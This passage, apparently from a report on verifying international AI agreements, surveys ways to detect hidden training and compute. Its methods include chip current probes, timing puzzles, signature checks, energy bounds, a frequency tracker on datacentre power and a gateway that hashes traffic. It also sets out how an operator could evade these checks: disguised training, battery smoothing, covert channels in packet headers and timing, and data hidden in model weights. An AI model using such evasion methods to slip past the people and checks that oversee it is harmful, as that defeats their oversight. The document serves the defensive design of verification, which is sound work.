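Rahman and Tajdari have to assume that the chips are tamper-resistant if the operator might falsify the counters. Gargiulo and Kulp avoid this assumption by using an instrument that the verifier owns.

Their probe is a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and picks up the magnetic field of the current inside. The readings never pass through the operator's software, so unless someone tampers with the probe or the wiring, the operator can change them only by changing the work the chip does.

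Gargiulo and Kulp attached the probe to one H200 and made 930 ordinary five-second recordings. They ran 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each doing inference and three kinds of training, along with 25 non-AI workloads. A random forest separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have given 55%.

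The inference recordings contained only prefill. This made the test harder in one respect, because prefill is the part of inference that most resembles training. But the 97% therefore does not cover decode, the phase in which a chatbot writes its answers.

The researchers then made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four strategies that slowed the training, broke up the weight update or mixed in inference. A classifier trained on three of the strategies detected the fourth at least 99% of the time, except when the fourth was LoRA mixed with inference, which it detected between 48% and 88% of the time. In those recordings the weight update took up only about 1% of the five-second window, so it hardly changed statistics calculated over the whole window.

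To catch it, Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that searches for the update directly. The rule measures the depth of the deepest dip in the current,

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average) / (median over the recording),

and also checks that the fluctuations during the dip are mostly slow ones, since an idle chip produces faster noise. Disguised LoRA typically had a depth of about 0.68, which means that the signal fell to a third of its usual strength. With the extra rule, the classifier detected this disguise at least 98% of the time. The researchers set the cutoff so that the rule added no false alarms on the original 930 recordings, but other software could produce similar dips for innocent reasons.

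In tests on four of the models, the disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning, so the same training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. A run on 38,000 H100s that would normally take 90 days would take between 125 and 293 days. A company racing its competitors might find that too slow, though a government might not.

The probe is simple, but installing it is very intrusive, because somebody has to enter the datacentre and attach one to the cables of every chip the verifier wants to monitor. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the regulator would also need a continuous presence on site and protection against tampering. Baker and colleagues list suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still have to design or identify.

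The amount of data is more manageable. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current about 10 million times a second, but the classifier was still 95% accurate at 38,000 samples a second. At two bytes per sample, the lower rate would produce about 6.6 gigabytes per chip per day, which a small processor beside the probe could reduce to a few statistics.

Operators have good reason to worry about what else a probe might reveal. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used broadly similar physical measurements to reconstruct a model's structure and weights, and even users' text. Operators would not want a rival state to own such a probe. A probe that samples more slowly would probably reveal less, and the verifier would lose little by agreeing to one because the useful signal lies mostly at low frequencies.

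### Timing tests without an instrument on site

Kimpson and colleagues expect that realistic agreements will rarely let inspectors get this close to the chips, so they study the power feed of a whole facility. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) examines what a verifier could learn with no instrument on site and without trusting the chip or the computer around it.

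The verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer. If the chip is busy with other work, the answer arrives late. Some puzzles load the circuits that multiply matrices, while others load the general-purpose cores or the memory. In the tests, larger language models running on the same chip generally caused longer delays.

The clearest result came from a memory test on an H100. The verifier stored 60 gigabytes of random data on the chip and, at unpredictable times, asked for a calculation that needed all of it. When the data was in the computer's ordinary memory instead of on the chip, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. A model with 72 billion weights left too little room on the chip for the data, so the answer was late.

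These tests can show that a chip is busy or that its memory is full, but not that it is training. The other workloads that Monfared and colleagues describe in the tests were mostly language models doing inference. The method therefore seems best suited to chips the operator has declared idle. A chip serving a chatbot could hardly spare 60 of its 80 gigabytes of memory, and the other puzzles run continuously, which uses power and slows legitimate work. Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would raise a false alarm or miss a busy chip.

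### Recording the permitted work instead

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubted that a general training detector would work against a state. They thought an operator could make training look like inference by accepting a slowdown of perhaps 20%, which a government could tolerate. They proposed recording the permitted work instead, a method Kimpson calls the signature check. While the operator's code runs an approved workload, an inspector reads the code and records the chip's power draw. After that, the inspector only has to monitor the power draw and investigate if it departs from the recording.

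Kimpson ran what appears to be the first test of this idea with a sensor outside the chip. A probe on one H200 recorded 23.4 hours of declared work (prefill, decode and idling), open and hidden training, and programs unrelated to AI. All the AI workloads used one small model with 168 million weights.

Kimpson trained the detector, an isolation forest, only on recordings of declared work. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values. A window that is unlike the rest ends up alone after a few splits and gets a high score. Kimpson used separate recordings of declared work to set the threshold so that 95% of their windows scored below it. The monitor raises an alarm only when three of the last five windows are above the threshold, so a single odd window can't trigger it.

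On the day of the test, the researcher hid 5-second to 4-minute episodes of training in declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that counted. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3 seconds. In separate recordings, the check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training under each of five types of disguise, although it had learned from none of them.

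The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but 8.35 of those hours were idle time, and that was when the alarm came. Only 0.475 hours, or about 28 minutes, were inference. With no alarms in T hours, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/T at the usual 95% confidence level:

3 / 0.475 ≈ 6.3 alarms an hour.

For the customer with 1,000 chips, the experiment therefore can't rule out 6,300 false alarms an hour. The real number may be far lower, and a verifier could reduce it by requiring alarms from many chips at once, since a large training run would occupy many together. Nobody has tested this approach with this method. Finding out whether the monitor is practical would take much longer recordings of inference.

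### Loud and silent failures

The check depends entirely on its reference, the recordings of declared work. Kimpson deliberately damaged the reference in several ways and found two kinds of failure.

A loud failure produces alarms on permitted work. When the reference contained only decode, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. The monitor is then useless until somebody adds the missing recordings, but the verifier knows something is wrong.

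The monitor can fail without raising any alarms. The detector learns what declared work looks like from one set of reference recordings, and a second set is used to set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson included idle time only in the second set, the idle windows were unlike anything the detector had learned from and got very high scores. This pushed the threshold above the scores of hidden training, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms, just as it would at a datacentre with no hidden training.

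An operator could cause a silent failure on purpose by training while the inspectors make their recordings. The threshold lies above 95% of the recorded windows, so it rises substantially once training makes up only about 5% of them. With that much training in the recordings, the monitor no longer detected one of the disguises at all.

Verifiers can check for such faults by running known training and seeing whether the monitor flags it. Kimpson's working monitor flagged all of this training, while the one with the misplaced idle recordings flagged 0.17%, so the test would have exposed the fault. But a test using ordinary training would not have exposed the effect of the 5% contamination, after which the monitor still flagged over 99% of ordinary training but missed disguised training. Kimpson concludes that the test has to use training that resembles the declared work as closely as hidden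 training would. Verifiers therefore still need examples of disguised training, although the detector does not learn from them.

The inspectors also have to make sure that no training can take place while they record. Kimpson compares this to checking nuclear warheads against a reference warhead, where the hard part is showing that the reference is genuine. One recording session is not enough, because a reference from about four minutes of decode flagged 11% of the other windows in the same run and 29% of the decode windows from other days.

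### Forbidden work or undeclared work

The three experiments represent two ways to check a declaration. A verifier can learn what training looks like and search for it, or learn what the declared work looks like and search for anything else.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | Nine counters in the chip | Supply current | Supply current |
| Chips | Nine GPU models, up to eight chips together | One H200 | One H200 |
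| Detector learns from | Training, inference and other work | Training, inference and other work | Declared work only |
| What an alarm suggests | Training | Training | Work that nobody declared |
| Detection of LoRA mixed with inference | 43% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the extra rule | Not tested |

A training detector can be built before the verifier knows what the operator runs, but it may fail on software that was not in its training data. Kimpson built two classifiers to Gargiulo and Kulp's design and tested them on the new recordings. The first, trained on both disguised training and ordinary workloads, caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also flagged every window of honest prefill. The second, trained only on ordinary workloads, flagged 2.4% of the prefill but completely missed one of the three runs. The comparison is rough, because Kimpson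 used different equipment and reached only 91% accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings.

The signature check did only slightly better than Kimpson's own classifier when both had learned from the same chip. Both detected all 188 episodes. The classifier raised three alarms during the 28 minutes of inference and the signature check raised none, but such a short test is weak evidence of which is better. The signature check's main advantage is that the verifier doesn't have to guess how someone might disguise training. It makes evasion harder in principle, because hidden training has to resemble one particular workload, not just avoid looking like training.

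The drawback is that any harmless change can raise an alarm. When the chip ran programs that had nothing to do with AI, Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. This was correct, since nobody had declared those programs, but a cloud provider whose customers run something new every day could not tolerate it. The method is better suited to a site that runs a few stable workloads, such as a large chatbot service under a treaty. Even there, an operator that updated its model or serving software would need a new recording, and the inspectors would need to see the code again. Baker and colleagues propose making the recordings on the verifier's own hardware instead. This would keep the operator from interfering, but it would work only if signatures recorded on one chip were valid on another.

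The scores for declared and undeclared work also overlapped slightly. In Kimpson's recordings, declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and training and other undeclared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The evasions did not adapt to the detector, but an operator with time to experiment could look for ways to score within that overlap. A commercial service would declare many models under changing loads, which would probably widen the range of scores for declared work and make undeclared work easier to hide. The perfect detection of 188 episodes is encouraging, but the test covered only a small model on one chip and an operator who did not respond to the detector.

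Neither approach helps where the legal categories overlap. A probe on chips that generate practice answers for reinforcement learning would record inference, but it could not show that the answers were later used in training. Ansari warns that the boundary may become less reliable as training and inference grow more alike. A verifier would then depend more on the operator's stated purpose for the work.

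### How much hidden work fits under a power reading

An agreement may limit the amount of computation as well as its kind. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work an operator could run without using suspiciously much energy. They write the total energy over a period as

E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀.

C₁ is the number of declared operations and C₂ the number of hidden ones, while r₁ and r₂ are the average energy per declared and per hidden operation. E₀ covers all other energy use, such as cooling and the power an idle chip draws. A perfect meter gives the verifier only the total energy, E.

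The energy per operation varies a great deal. It depends on the number format, the values that the chip multiplies and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. To avoid accusing an honest operator, the verifier has to accept any total that the declared work could have produced at its most expensive. If the work actually cost less, the difference can pay for hidden operations. Their number is at most

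C₂ ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × C₁ + ΔE₀] / r₂,

where r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible costs of a declared operation, ΔE₀ is the uncertainty in everything else, and r₂ takes its lowest plausible value. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Measurements on A100s put the most work that could be hidden at 116% of the chip's full capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. This is an upper limit that real schedules may not reach, but Kimpson and colleagues also found a schedule that hid at least 41%. The 1,000 H100s can perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations a month at full speed, so if 41% could be hidden on them too, more than 10²⁴ operations could go unnoticed every month.

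The ceiling falls to 5.9% under the tightest conditions considered, in which the verifier can rerun the declared work at the same operating point and measure how much power it uses. For the 1,000 chips, that would be about 1.5 × 10²³ operations a month. Both ceilings assume that the declared work took place, which a power meter cannot confirm.

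## Detecting training from a datacentre's power feed

A meter that takes several readings a second records how the load rises and falls, as well as the total energy used. A large training run can make a whole datacentre's load fluctuate in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by Kimpson and colleagues, presents a way to find that rhythm using only a sealed meter on the cables that feed a rack or a building.

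### Why training has a rhythm

A training run's power draw falls each time the chips stop computing to exchange gradients. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes production runs at Microsoft and OpenAI in which a chip draws close to its maximum power while it computes and can fall close to idle power while it communicates. A run on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts in one phase and 7 in the other, according to *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026).

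The swing reaches the main feed because all the chips pause together. When 10,000 chips fluctuate in step, their combined fluctuation is 10,000 times that of one chip. It would be only about 100 times (√10,000) if they fluctuated independently, because most of the ups and downs would cancel.

During inference, chips don't all pause at the same time. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) reports that a chip draws 80% to 90% of its rated power while reading a prompt and 40% to 60% while writing the answer. Total power draw closely follows the number of requests in progress, and users don't send requests at regular intervals. The machines behind a large chatbot also work separately, so the fluctuations in their power draw partly cancel out.

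The frequency of a real training run's power swings drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip. An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the run by tens of per cent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours. If a step slows from 1 second to 1.25, the frequency falls from 1 hertz (one cycle a second) to 0.8, and a detector tuned to exactly 1 hertz would miss the run.

### A simulated datacentre

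Companies rarely publish second-by-second power readings for whole facilities, so Kimpson and colleagues simulated them. They took their model of training from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), a study of grid stability. Each simulated run cycles at its own frequency, between 0.5 and 1.5 hertz. The chips compute for 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% for the rest. This swing is smaller than the one Jensen and colleagues describe, so the simulation is conservative in this respect. Kimpson and colleagues added the drift to Ko and Zhu's model themselves.

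They had to build their own model of inference, with a steady load, random fluctuations over a broad range of frequencies, and short bursts when prompts arrive. They deliberately gave it more fluctuation than training has in the frequency range the detector searches, so that the detector could not succeed just by looking for large swings.

The verifier has to decide whether the site's main workload is inference, as the operator declared, or a training run that the operator has secretly put in its place. In both cases the main workload has 90% of the site's AI power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. These small jobs have weak rhythms of their own, which the detector must not mistake for a large run. The simulated meter takes 20 readings a second, and the verifier judges five minutes of readings at a time.

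### Following a wandering frequency

The detector is a Viterbi tracker, an algorithm that finds the best path through a series of uncertain measurements. Sonar engineers developed this way of following a changing frequency, and physicists later adopted it to search for gravitational waves.

The tracker cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds each. For each slice, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, and calculates

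contrast = ln(strength at this frequency / median strength in the slice).

A contrast of 0 means the fluctuation is as strong as the median, 1 means it is 2.7 times as strong, and 4 means 55 times. The tracker then chooses one frequency in each slice and adds up the contrasts, subtracting one point for every step to a neighbouring frequency. The penalty reflects the assumption that a real rhythm drifts slowly, whereas the strongest frequency in random noise jumps around.

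Here is a small example with invented contrasts for four slices and three frequencies:

| Frequency | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0000 Hz | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9375 Hz | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.8750 Hz | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The best path starts at 0.875 hertz, moves up to 0.9375 for two slices and ends at 1.0. Its contrasts add up to 4 + 4 + 3 + 4 = 15, and it loses two points for its two steps, so it scores 13. Choosing the highest contrast in every slice gives 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16, but that path goes up one step, down one and up two, so it loses four points and scores 12. Staying at 0.9375 hertz loses no points but scores only 10. The tracker therefore doesn't return to 0.875 hertz in the third slice, because the higher contrast there would add one point and the extra steps would subtract two.

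For each frequency in each slice, the tracker keeps only the best path that ends there. A path can reach 0.9375 hertz in slice 2 from 0.875 with 4 − 1 = 3 points, from 0.9375 with 1, or from 1.0 with −1. The tracker keeps the path with 3 points and adds the new contrast of 4, for a total of 7. It can discard the other two because whatever happens later would add the same amount to all three. With 23 frequencies and 36 slices, there are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, but this method needs fewer than 20,000 comparisons.

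The final score is the total divided by the number of slices, or 13 / 4 = 3.25 in the example. Even pure noise has a best path, so the verifier needs a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set theirs at about 0.91, the score that 1% of simulated recordings of declared work exceeded.

### Detection and the meter it needs

The tracker outperforms a simpler detector that looks for a fixed frequency, mostly because it follows the drift in a training run's rhythm. When the operator did not try to hide, the tracker detected every run with a typical drift of up to 0.4 hertz, and 96% of runs at 1.5 hertz, the largest drift tested. The simpler detector found 98% of runs with no drift, but only 59% at 0.1 hertz and 23% at 0.4 hertz.

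The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 32% with a one-second average, because it blurs together the high and low parts of a one-second cycle. A meter that filters out fast variations before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second. Ordinary utility records are far too coarse, since utilities compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, according to Choukse and colleagues. The data is easy to handle, because two readings a second add up to 172,800 a day, fewer than Gargiulo and Kulp's chip probe takes in five seconds at its lower sampling rate.

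### An operator who tries to hide

Kimpson and colleagues then assumed that the operator knows exactly how the detector works. They tested eight general ways of disturbing or masking the rhythm, at 46 settings in all, and the tracker still caught at least 95% of the training at 43 of those settings. Only an extremely irregular training schedule hid most of the training, and the strongest version they found hid 73% of the five-minute windows.

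An irregular schedule doesn't slow the chips down, but the model learns less from each operation. In a small experiment, the strongest version needed 93% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same result, or 81% more after the researchers tuned both. Another version needed 267% more and was easier to detect, so the 93% figure is the relevant one for a verifier. With 93% more compute, a 90-day run on 38,000 H100s would take 174 days, or would need about 73,000 chips to finish in 90.

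The experiment was far smaller than such a run. Its model had 30 million weights and was trained on 400 million tokens, which takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than a billionth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws. Nobody has measured the penalty at frontier scale, and an operator with a large budget might find a schedule with a smaller penalty.

A verifier can also watch for longer than five minutes. Judging each window separately would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site, so Kimpson and colleagues accumulate evidence instead. The verifier compares each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated honest windows and calculates p, roughly the share of honest windows that score at least as high. It then multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by

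1 / (2√p).

A window with p = 0.5 multiplies the total by 0.71. A window that outscores all 5,000 multiplies it by 35, so two of those at the start would bring the total to about 1,250. The verifier raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000. At an honest site the multiplier averages 1, so the total does not tend to grow. If the windows are independent, the chance that it ever passes 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the verifier watches.

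In 2,000 simulated days at honest sites, this rule raised three false alarms. Of 200 runs that used the strongest concealment, it caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. For nearly all of the remaining 13%, the evidence did not grow on average, so continuing the same test would not catch them unless something about the run changed. A verifier therefore can't assume that the test will eventually detect a 90-day run.

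### How many operations a joule can hide

The same three researchers reached a much less encouraging result in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, which is about measuring the amount of computation, whatever its kind. As the previous section described, energy readings could leave room for hidden work equal to as much as 116% of a chip's capacity, and 41% was hidden in an actual schedule.

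On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured energy use of 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, so a hundred joules could power from 5 × 10¹² to 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations. The number format alone changes the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, and the values being multiplied change it by a factor of almost 2. Even if a verifier can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the energy per operation could still be from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

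The 116% ceiling assumes that the declared work, the hidden work and the chip's idle power are all as favourable to the cheater as possible at once. The 41% comes from pairs of ten-second runs that did the same declared work and used nearly the same energy. In each pair, one run did the declared work with less energy and used the energy saved for hidden operations. The true limit for a verifier who has a power meter and has confirmed the number format lies between the two figures.

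More information lowers the ceiling, and each row of this table adds to the one above:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most work that could be hidden |
|---|---|
| The declared work used the declared number format | 116% of capacity |
| Its energy cost, from rerunning it at a known clock speed | 34% |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as the tested language-model layers | 7.1% |
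| The chips were loaded and running, not cold | 5.9% |

The lower ceilings in the table may be hard to achieve in practice. No method of confirming the clock speed is ready for use, and without one, rerunning the work leaves the ceiling near 100%. The drop from 34% to 7.1% depends on an assumption about the hidden work, which the verifier can't inspect. All the energy readings also came from the chips' own counters. An outside meter would include the power used by cooling and lost in power conversion, which is uncertain.

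Power readings are more useful for confirming that chips are switched off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this as highly feasible within a year, provided the verifier knows about any on-site generators. Confirming that chips are on but idle is harder. An A100's idle power draw is uncertain by about 41 watts, which by the same calculation could hide work using up to a quarter of the chip's capacity.

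Power use is also a weak guide to undeclared sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, but other electricity users draw as much, so the size of the load alone doesn't identify the chips. It adds that an operator could generate its own electricity.

The two results are compatible because the tracker subtracts the average power and uses only the timing of the fluctuations, while the energy calculation uses only the total. Hidden training could therefore pass an energy check and still show a detectable rhythm. The weak energy limit matters if an agreement allows small training runs but bans large ones, because the tracker would also detect permitted runs and the verifier would then need to know how large they were. This makes a power meter better suited to enforcing a ban on training at a site than a cap on the size of training runs.

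### Other loads with the same rhythm

The tracker detects a regular schedule, which work other than training can also have. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train nothing, including a looping non-AI program, a power controller that switches up and down, and a model whose requests arrive in regular waves. They replaced the verifier's single score with three more elaborate classifiers, and each flagged every load as training at least 97% of the time. A better algorithm can't fix this, because no detector that has only the power trace can distinguish two loads that produce the same trace.

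Such loads do exist, though how often honest sites would run them is an open question. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power of real chips serving language models and found a repeating cycle when the number of simultaneous requests was constant. The requests start together and finish at about the same time, and then the next batch starts, so a cycle lasts about as long as one answer takes to write. At 50 tokens a second, answers of roughly 30 to 170 tokens would produce a cycle within the tracker's range. A company using a model to label millions of documents overnight might well set off an alarm. A public chatbot is less likely to, because its users arrive at random and get answers of different lengths.

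Kimpson and colleagues suggest that verifiers keep a list, as physicists do for gravitational-wave detectors, of the frequencies at which each site's signal is known to fluctuate for harmless reasons. Someone would have to study the site's equipment to compile the list, and an operator who knew it could hide training by timing it to match a listed frequency.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

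Nobody has yet tested the tracker on the power feed of a real datacentre. Ko and Zhu's training profiles resemble published traces, and researchers at Amazon and Meta told them that the behaviour matched their experience, but Ko and Zhu had no facility data to compare the profiles with numerically. The inference model has less support, and the detection threshold depends on it. If real inference is more regular than the simulated inference, the false-alarm rate will be above 1%.

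The assumed rhythm may also be too fast for the largest runs. Choukse and colleagues report that power dips anywhere from more than once a second to once every few tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. Jensen and colleagues used a trace based on one of their production runs, and its largest dips came about 22 seconds apart. Llama 3.1 405B gives a similar warning. Meta trained it on up to 16,384 H100s with batches of 16 million tokens, at about 41% utilisation on that many chips. One step therefore took about

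(6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 16 × 10⁶) / (16,384 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.41) ≈ 5.9 seconds,

or 0.17 hertz. The tracker's range stops at 0.3. Sharp dips also cause fluctuations at multiples of their basic frequency, and Choukse and colleagues found much of the fluctuation in their trace between 0.2 and 3 hertz, so the tracker might still pick up such a run. A verifier could also search lower frequencies by using longer slices. Both ideas need testing on real recordings.

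In most of the simulations, hidden training was the site's dominant load. When its share fell to 20%, the tracker still detected it every time, but the rest of the load was smaller training and fine-tuning jobs. The simulations therefore don't show that the tracker could find a modest training run beside a much larger chatbot service.

### Batteries and power smoothing

Operators have a good reason to remove the rhythm from their power draw even if they have nothing to hide, because large, regular swings can damage power stations and destabilise the grid. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that the body responsible for North American grid reliability has raised concerns about these swings. Utilities may limit how fast and how far a datacentre's load can swing.

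Nvidia's GB200 systems do some smoothing inside the chip, by limiting how fast power can change and keeping it above a minimum level. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, a minimum of 90% of rated power increased a training run's energy use by 10.5%. The GB200 still lets power vary by at least 20% of its rated level, so some of the rhythm should remain. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated an operator that filled the dips in power with extra work, the tracker still detected every run.

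Batteries are a greater threat to the method. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that charges a battery when a rack's demand falls and discharges it when demand rises. It limited changes in the grid load to 10% of the rack's rated power per second. According to its design formula, it weakens fluctuations above about 0.016 hertz (0.1 / 2π) and reduces those at 1 hertz by a factor of about 63. That reduction would shrink the 28-megawatt swing of a 50,000-GPU run to about 0.4 megawatts. The battery would also weaken the random fluctuations around the training rhythm, so a very precise meter might still detect the rhythm, but nobody has tried this.

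Jensen and colleagues put the cost of their system at less than 1.25% of the price of a GB200 rack. An operator would much rather pay that than use 93% more compute, so the claim that hiding training is expensive holds only if the meter sits between the battery and the chips. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose either moving the meter there or metering the battery itself, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the racks, both solutions need far more meters. At 72 chips to a rack, a run on 38,000 chips would need about 530 meters, and inspectors would have to seal each one.

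## Recording all traffic at the datacentre gateway

A battery can smooth a datacentre's power draw without changing the data that goes in and out. A company that trains a model in secret usually wants to use it elsewhere, so the weights eventually have to leave the site. Cankaya and colleagues propose recording hashes of all traffic at the gateway. Their Secure Gateway Device, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, keeps this record in a form the operator cannot alter afterwards.

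### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change to the input gives a completely different hash. Nobody has found a practical way to calculate the input from the hash.

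Suppose the site with 1,000 chips sends a user a long answer about French history, and the device sends the verifier a hash of it. Three months later, the verifier challenges the operator to produce the data behind that hash. Hashing the original answer again gives the same result, but changing even a single comma gives a different one. Finding another text with the same hash would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts, so the operator cannot feasibly substitute a different answer. Cryptographers call such a hash a commitment. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes more flexible versions, which let the operator reveal chosen parts of the data and prove that they match the commitment.

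One hash can cover many packets, the small units in which networks carry data. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. If answers of 120 and 70 tokens are sent in sequence, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The operator has to record where each group starts and ends within the answers, because it can only match the hash by rebuilding exactly the same 150 packets. Larger groups mean fewer hashes to store but more work to reproduce for each check. With one hash a month, each check would require reproducing a month of work.

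### The path of one packet

A packet consists of its contents and several headers, which hold the addresses and other details that the network needs to deliver it. A packet that carries a user's question would pass through the site like this:

1. It arrives, still encrypted, at the router that connects the datacentre to the outside world.
2. A gateway computer removes the transport encryption, the kind that also protects web pages, and passes the packet to the device. If the operator encrypts its internal traffic too, the device hashes the encrypted data, and the operator has to keep the keys.
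3. Inside the device, a component known as an active warden overwrites every header field that the sender could have chosen freely.
4. The warden holds the packet for a moment and releases it on a fixed schedule.
5. A hash processor calculates a hash of the contents, usually together with those of neighbouring packets.
6. The packet continues to the server that runs the model. The answer takes the same route in reverse.

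The headers need cleaning because an operator could hide messages in them. When a computer opens a connection, it picks a port number from a range of about 28,000. Any of them works, so the choice can carry almost 15 bits of hidden information. The warden replaces the number with a random one and keeps a table of the originals so that replies still reach the right program. It sets unused padding to zero. Other fields have to stay unpredictable, because an attacker who could guess them might hijack the connection.

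Timing can carry a message in the same way, with a short gap between packets for 0 and a long one for 1. The fixed schedule removes most of this signal but adds a delay of perhaps 10 to 100 milliseconds. A chatbot's users would hardly notice, because the whole answer arrives slightly later and the delay does not build up from one token to the next.

### Two sides that watch each other's hardware

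Neither side would want to rely on a processor the other supplied, because the verifier's chip might copy the operator's secrets and the operator's chip might let hidden data through. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey's conclusion that no single way of inspecting a chip gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Their design lets each side use its own processors and watch the other's.

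Monitoring depends on passive optical splitters, pieces of glass fibre that send a fixed share of the light into a second fibre without software or a power supply. An optical isolator lets light travel in only one direction. Together, the two devices give one side a copy of a signal but no way to change the signal.

The verifier trusts the hash processor, and the operator receives a copy of its output through a splitter. Because the operator has the original data, it can calculate every hash itself and confirm that the verifier is getting nothing else. The processor could still pass information to the verifier by sending some hashes slightly early or late, so the hashes go through a second timing device controlled by the operator. The operator might use that device to alter the hashes, so the hash processor checks the device's output through another splitter. The hashes then travel to the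 verifier on a dedicated fibre, and both sides can record when they arrive.

If either the operator or the verifier chose the warden's random numbers alone, it could use them to send messages. The two sides therefore generate the numbers together, using a coin-flip protocol. Each side picks a number and sends the other a commitment to it. Once both have the other's commitment, they reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. If the operator picked 1011 and the verifier 0110, the result is 1101. As long as one side picks at random, the other can't steer the result, because it had to commit before seeing the first side's number. The two sides prepare these numbers in advance and use them in a strict order. Both know which number should appear in each header, so either can catch a faulty warden by watching its output.

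Each side still needs processors it trusts, and somebody has to check that the splitters and cables are what they appear to be. Checking them is much easier than looking for a hidden circuit among billions of transistors.

### What a matching hash proves

When an operator produces data that matches a hash, the verifier knows that this data crossed the gateway at the recorded time. The match does not show which model produced the data. To check that, a secured facility has to rerun the declared work and compare the results. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* explains that this facility needs its own network tap because it may have to use a copy of the operator's untrusted equipment.

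An operator could still train a model in secret and leave the weights on the site's disks. If it used the new model to answer customers, rerunning the customers' questions on the declared model would probably reveal that a different model had answered. To use the new model elsewhere, the operator would have to get the weights past the gateway. The weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, which would be hard to disguise as ordinary chatbot answers.

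Secret research is much harder to contain because its results can be tiny. An operator could test 1,000 training recipes on its chips, then send out a 10-bit number identifying the best one. Cankaya and colleagues think trying to block every bit is probably futile. They recommend combining the gateway with other evidence of how the chips spend their time.

The hashes do not show whether the declared work was allowed. Once the facility has the original data, it can test the work against whatever rules the parties have agreed.

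A failed match does not prove cheating either. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a stray cosmic ray or a software error could also cause one. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but accepting every excuse would make cheating safe. The two sides therefore need to test the system together beforehand to learn how often honest mismatches occur.

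All of this assumes that the data has no other way out. One 28-terabyte hard drive could hold more than thirty copies of the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, so guards would have to search people and equipment leaving the site. Researchers have also sent data out of isolated computers by radio emissions, signals on power lines and heat, none of which the gateway detects.

The design also assumes that the site mainly serves a language model to outside customers. A site that openly trains models would be harder to monitor, because it has a legitimate reason to export weights. Changing the last bit of each weight barely affects a model, so a model with 405 billion weights could carry about 51 gigabytes of hidden data. The verifier would have to reproduce the training exactly to rule out such hidden data.

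### Storage, speed and cost

The verifier can challenge any hash only if the operator keeps all the original data. To estimate how much that is, Cankaya and colleagues consider 100,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. They assume that every token goes out in its own message of 200 bytes, most of it labels and punctuation for the receiving software. In a year, the site would send

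100,000 × 2,000 × 200 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁸ bytes,

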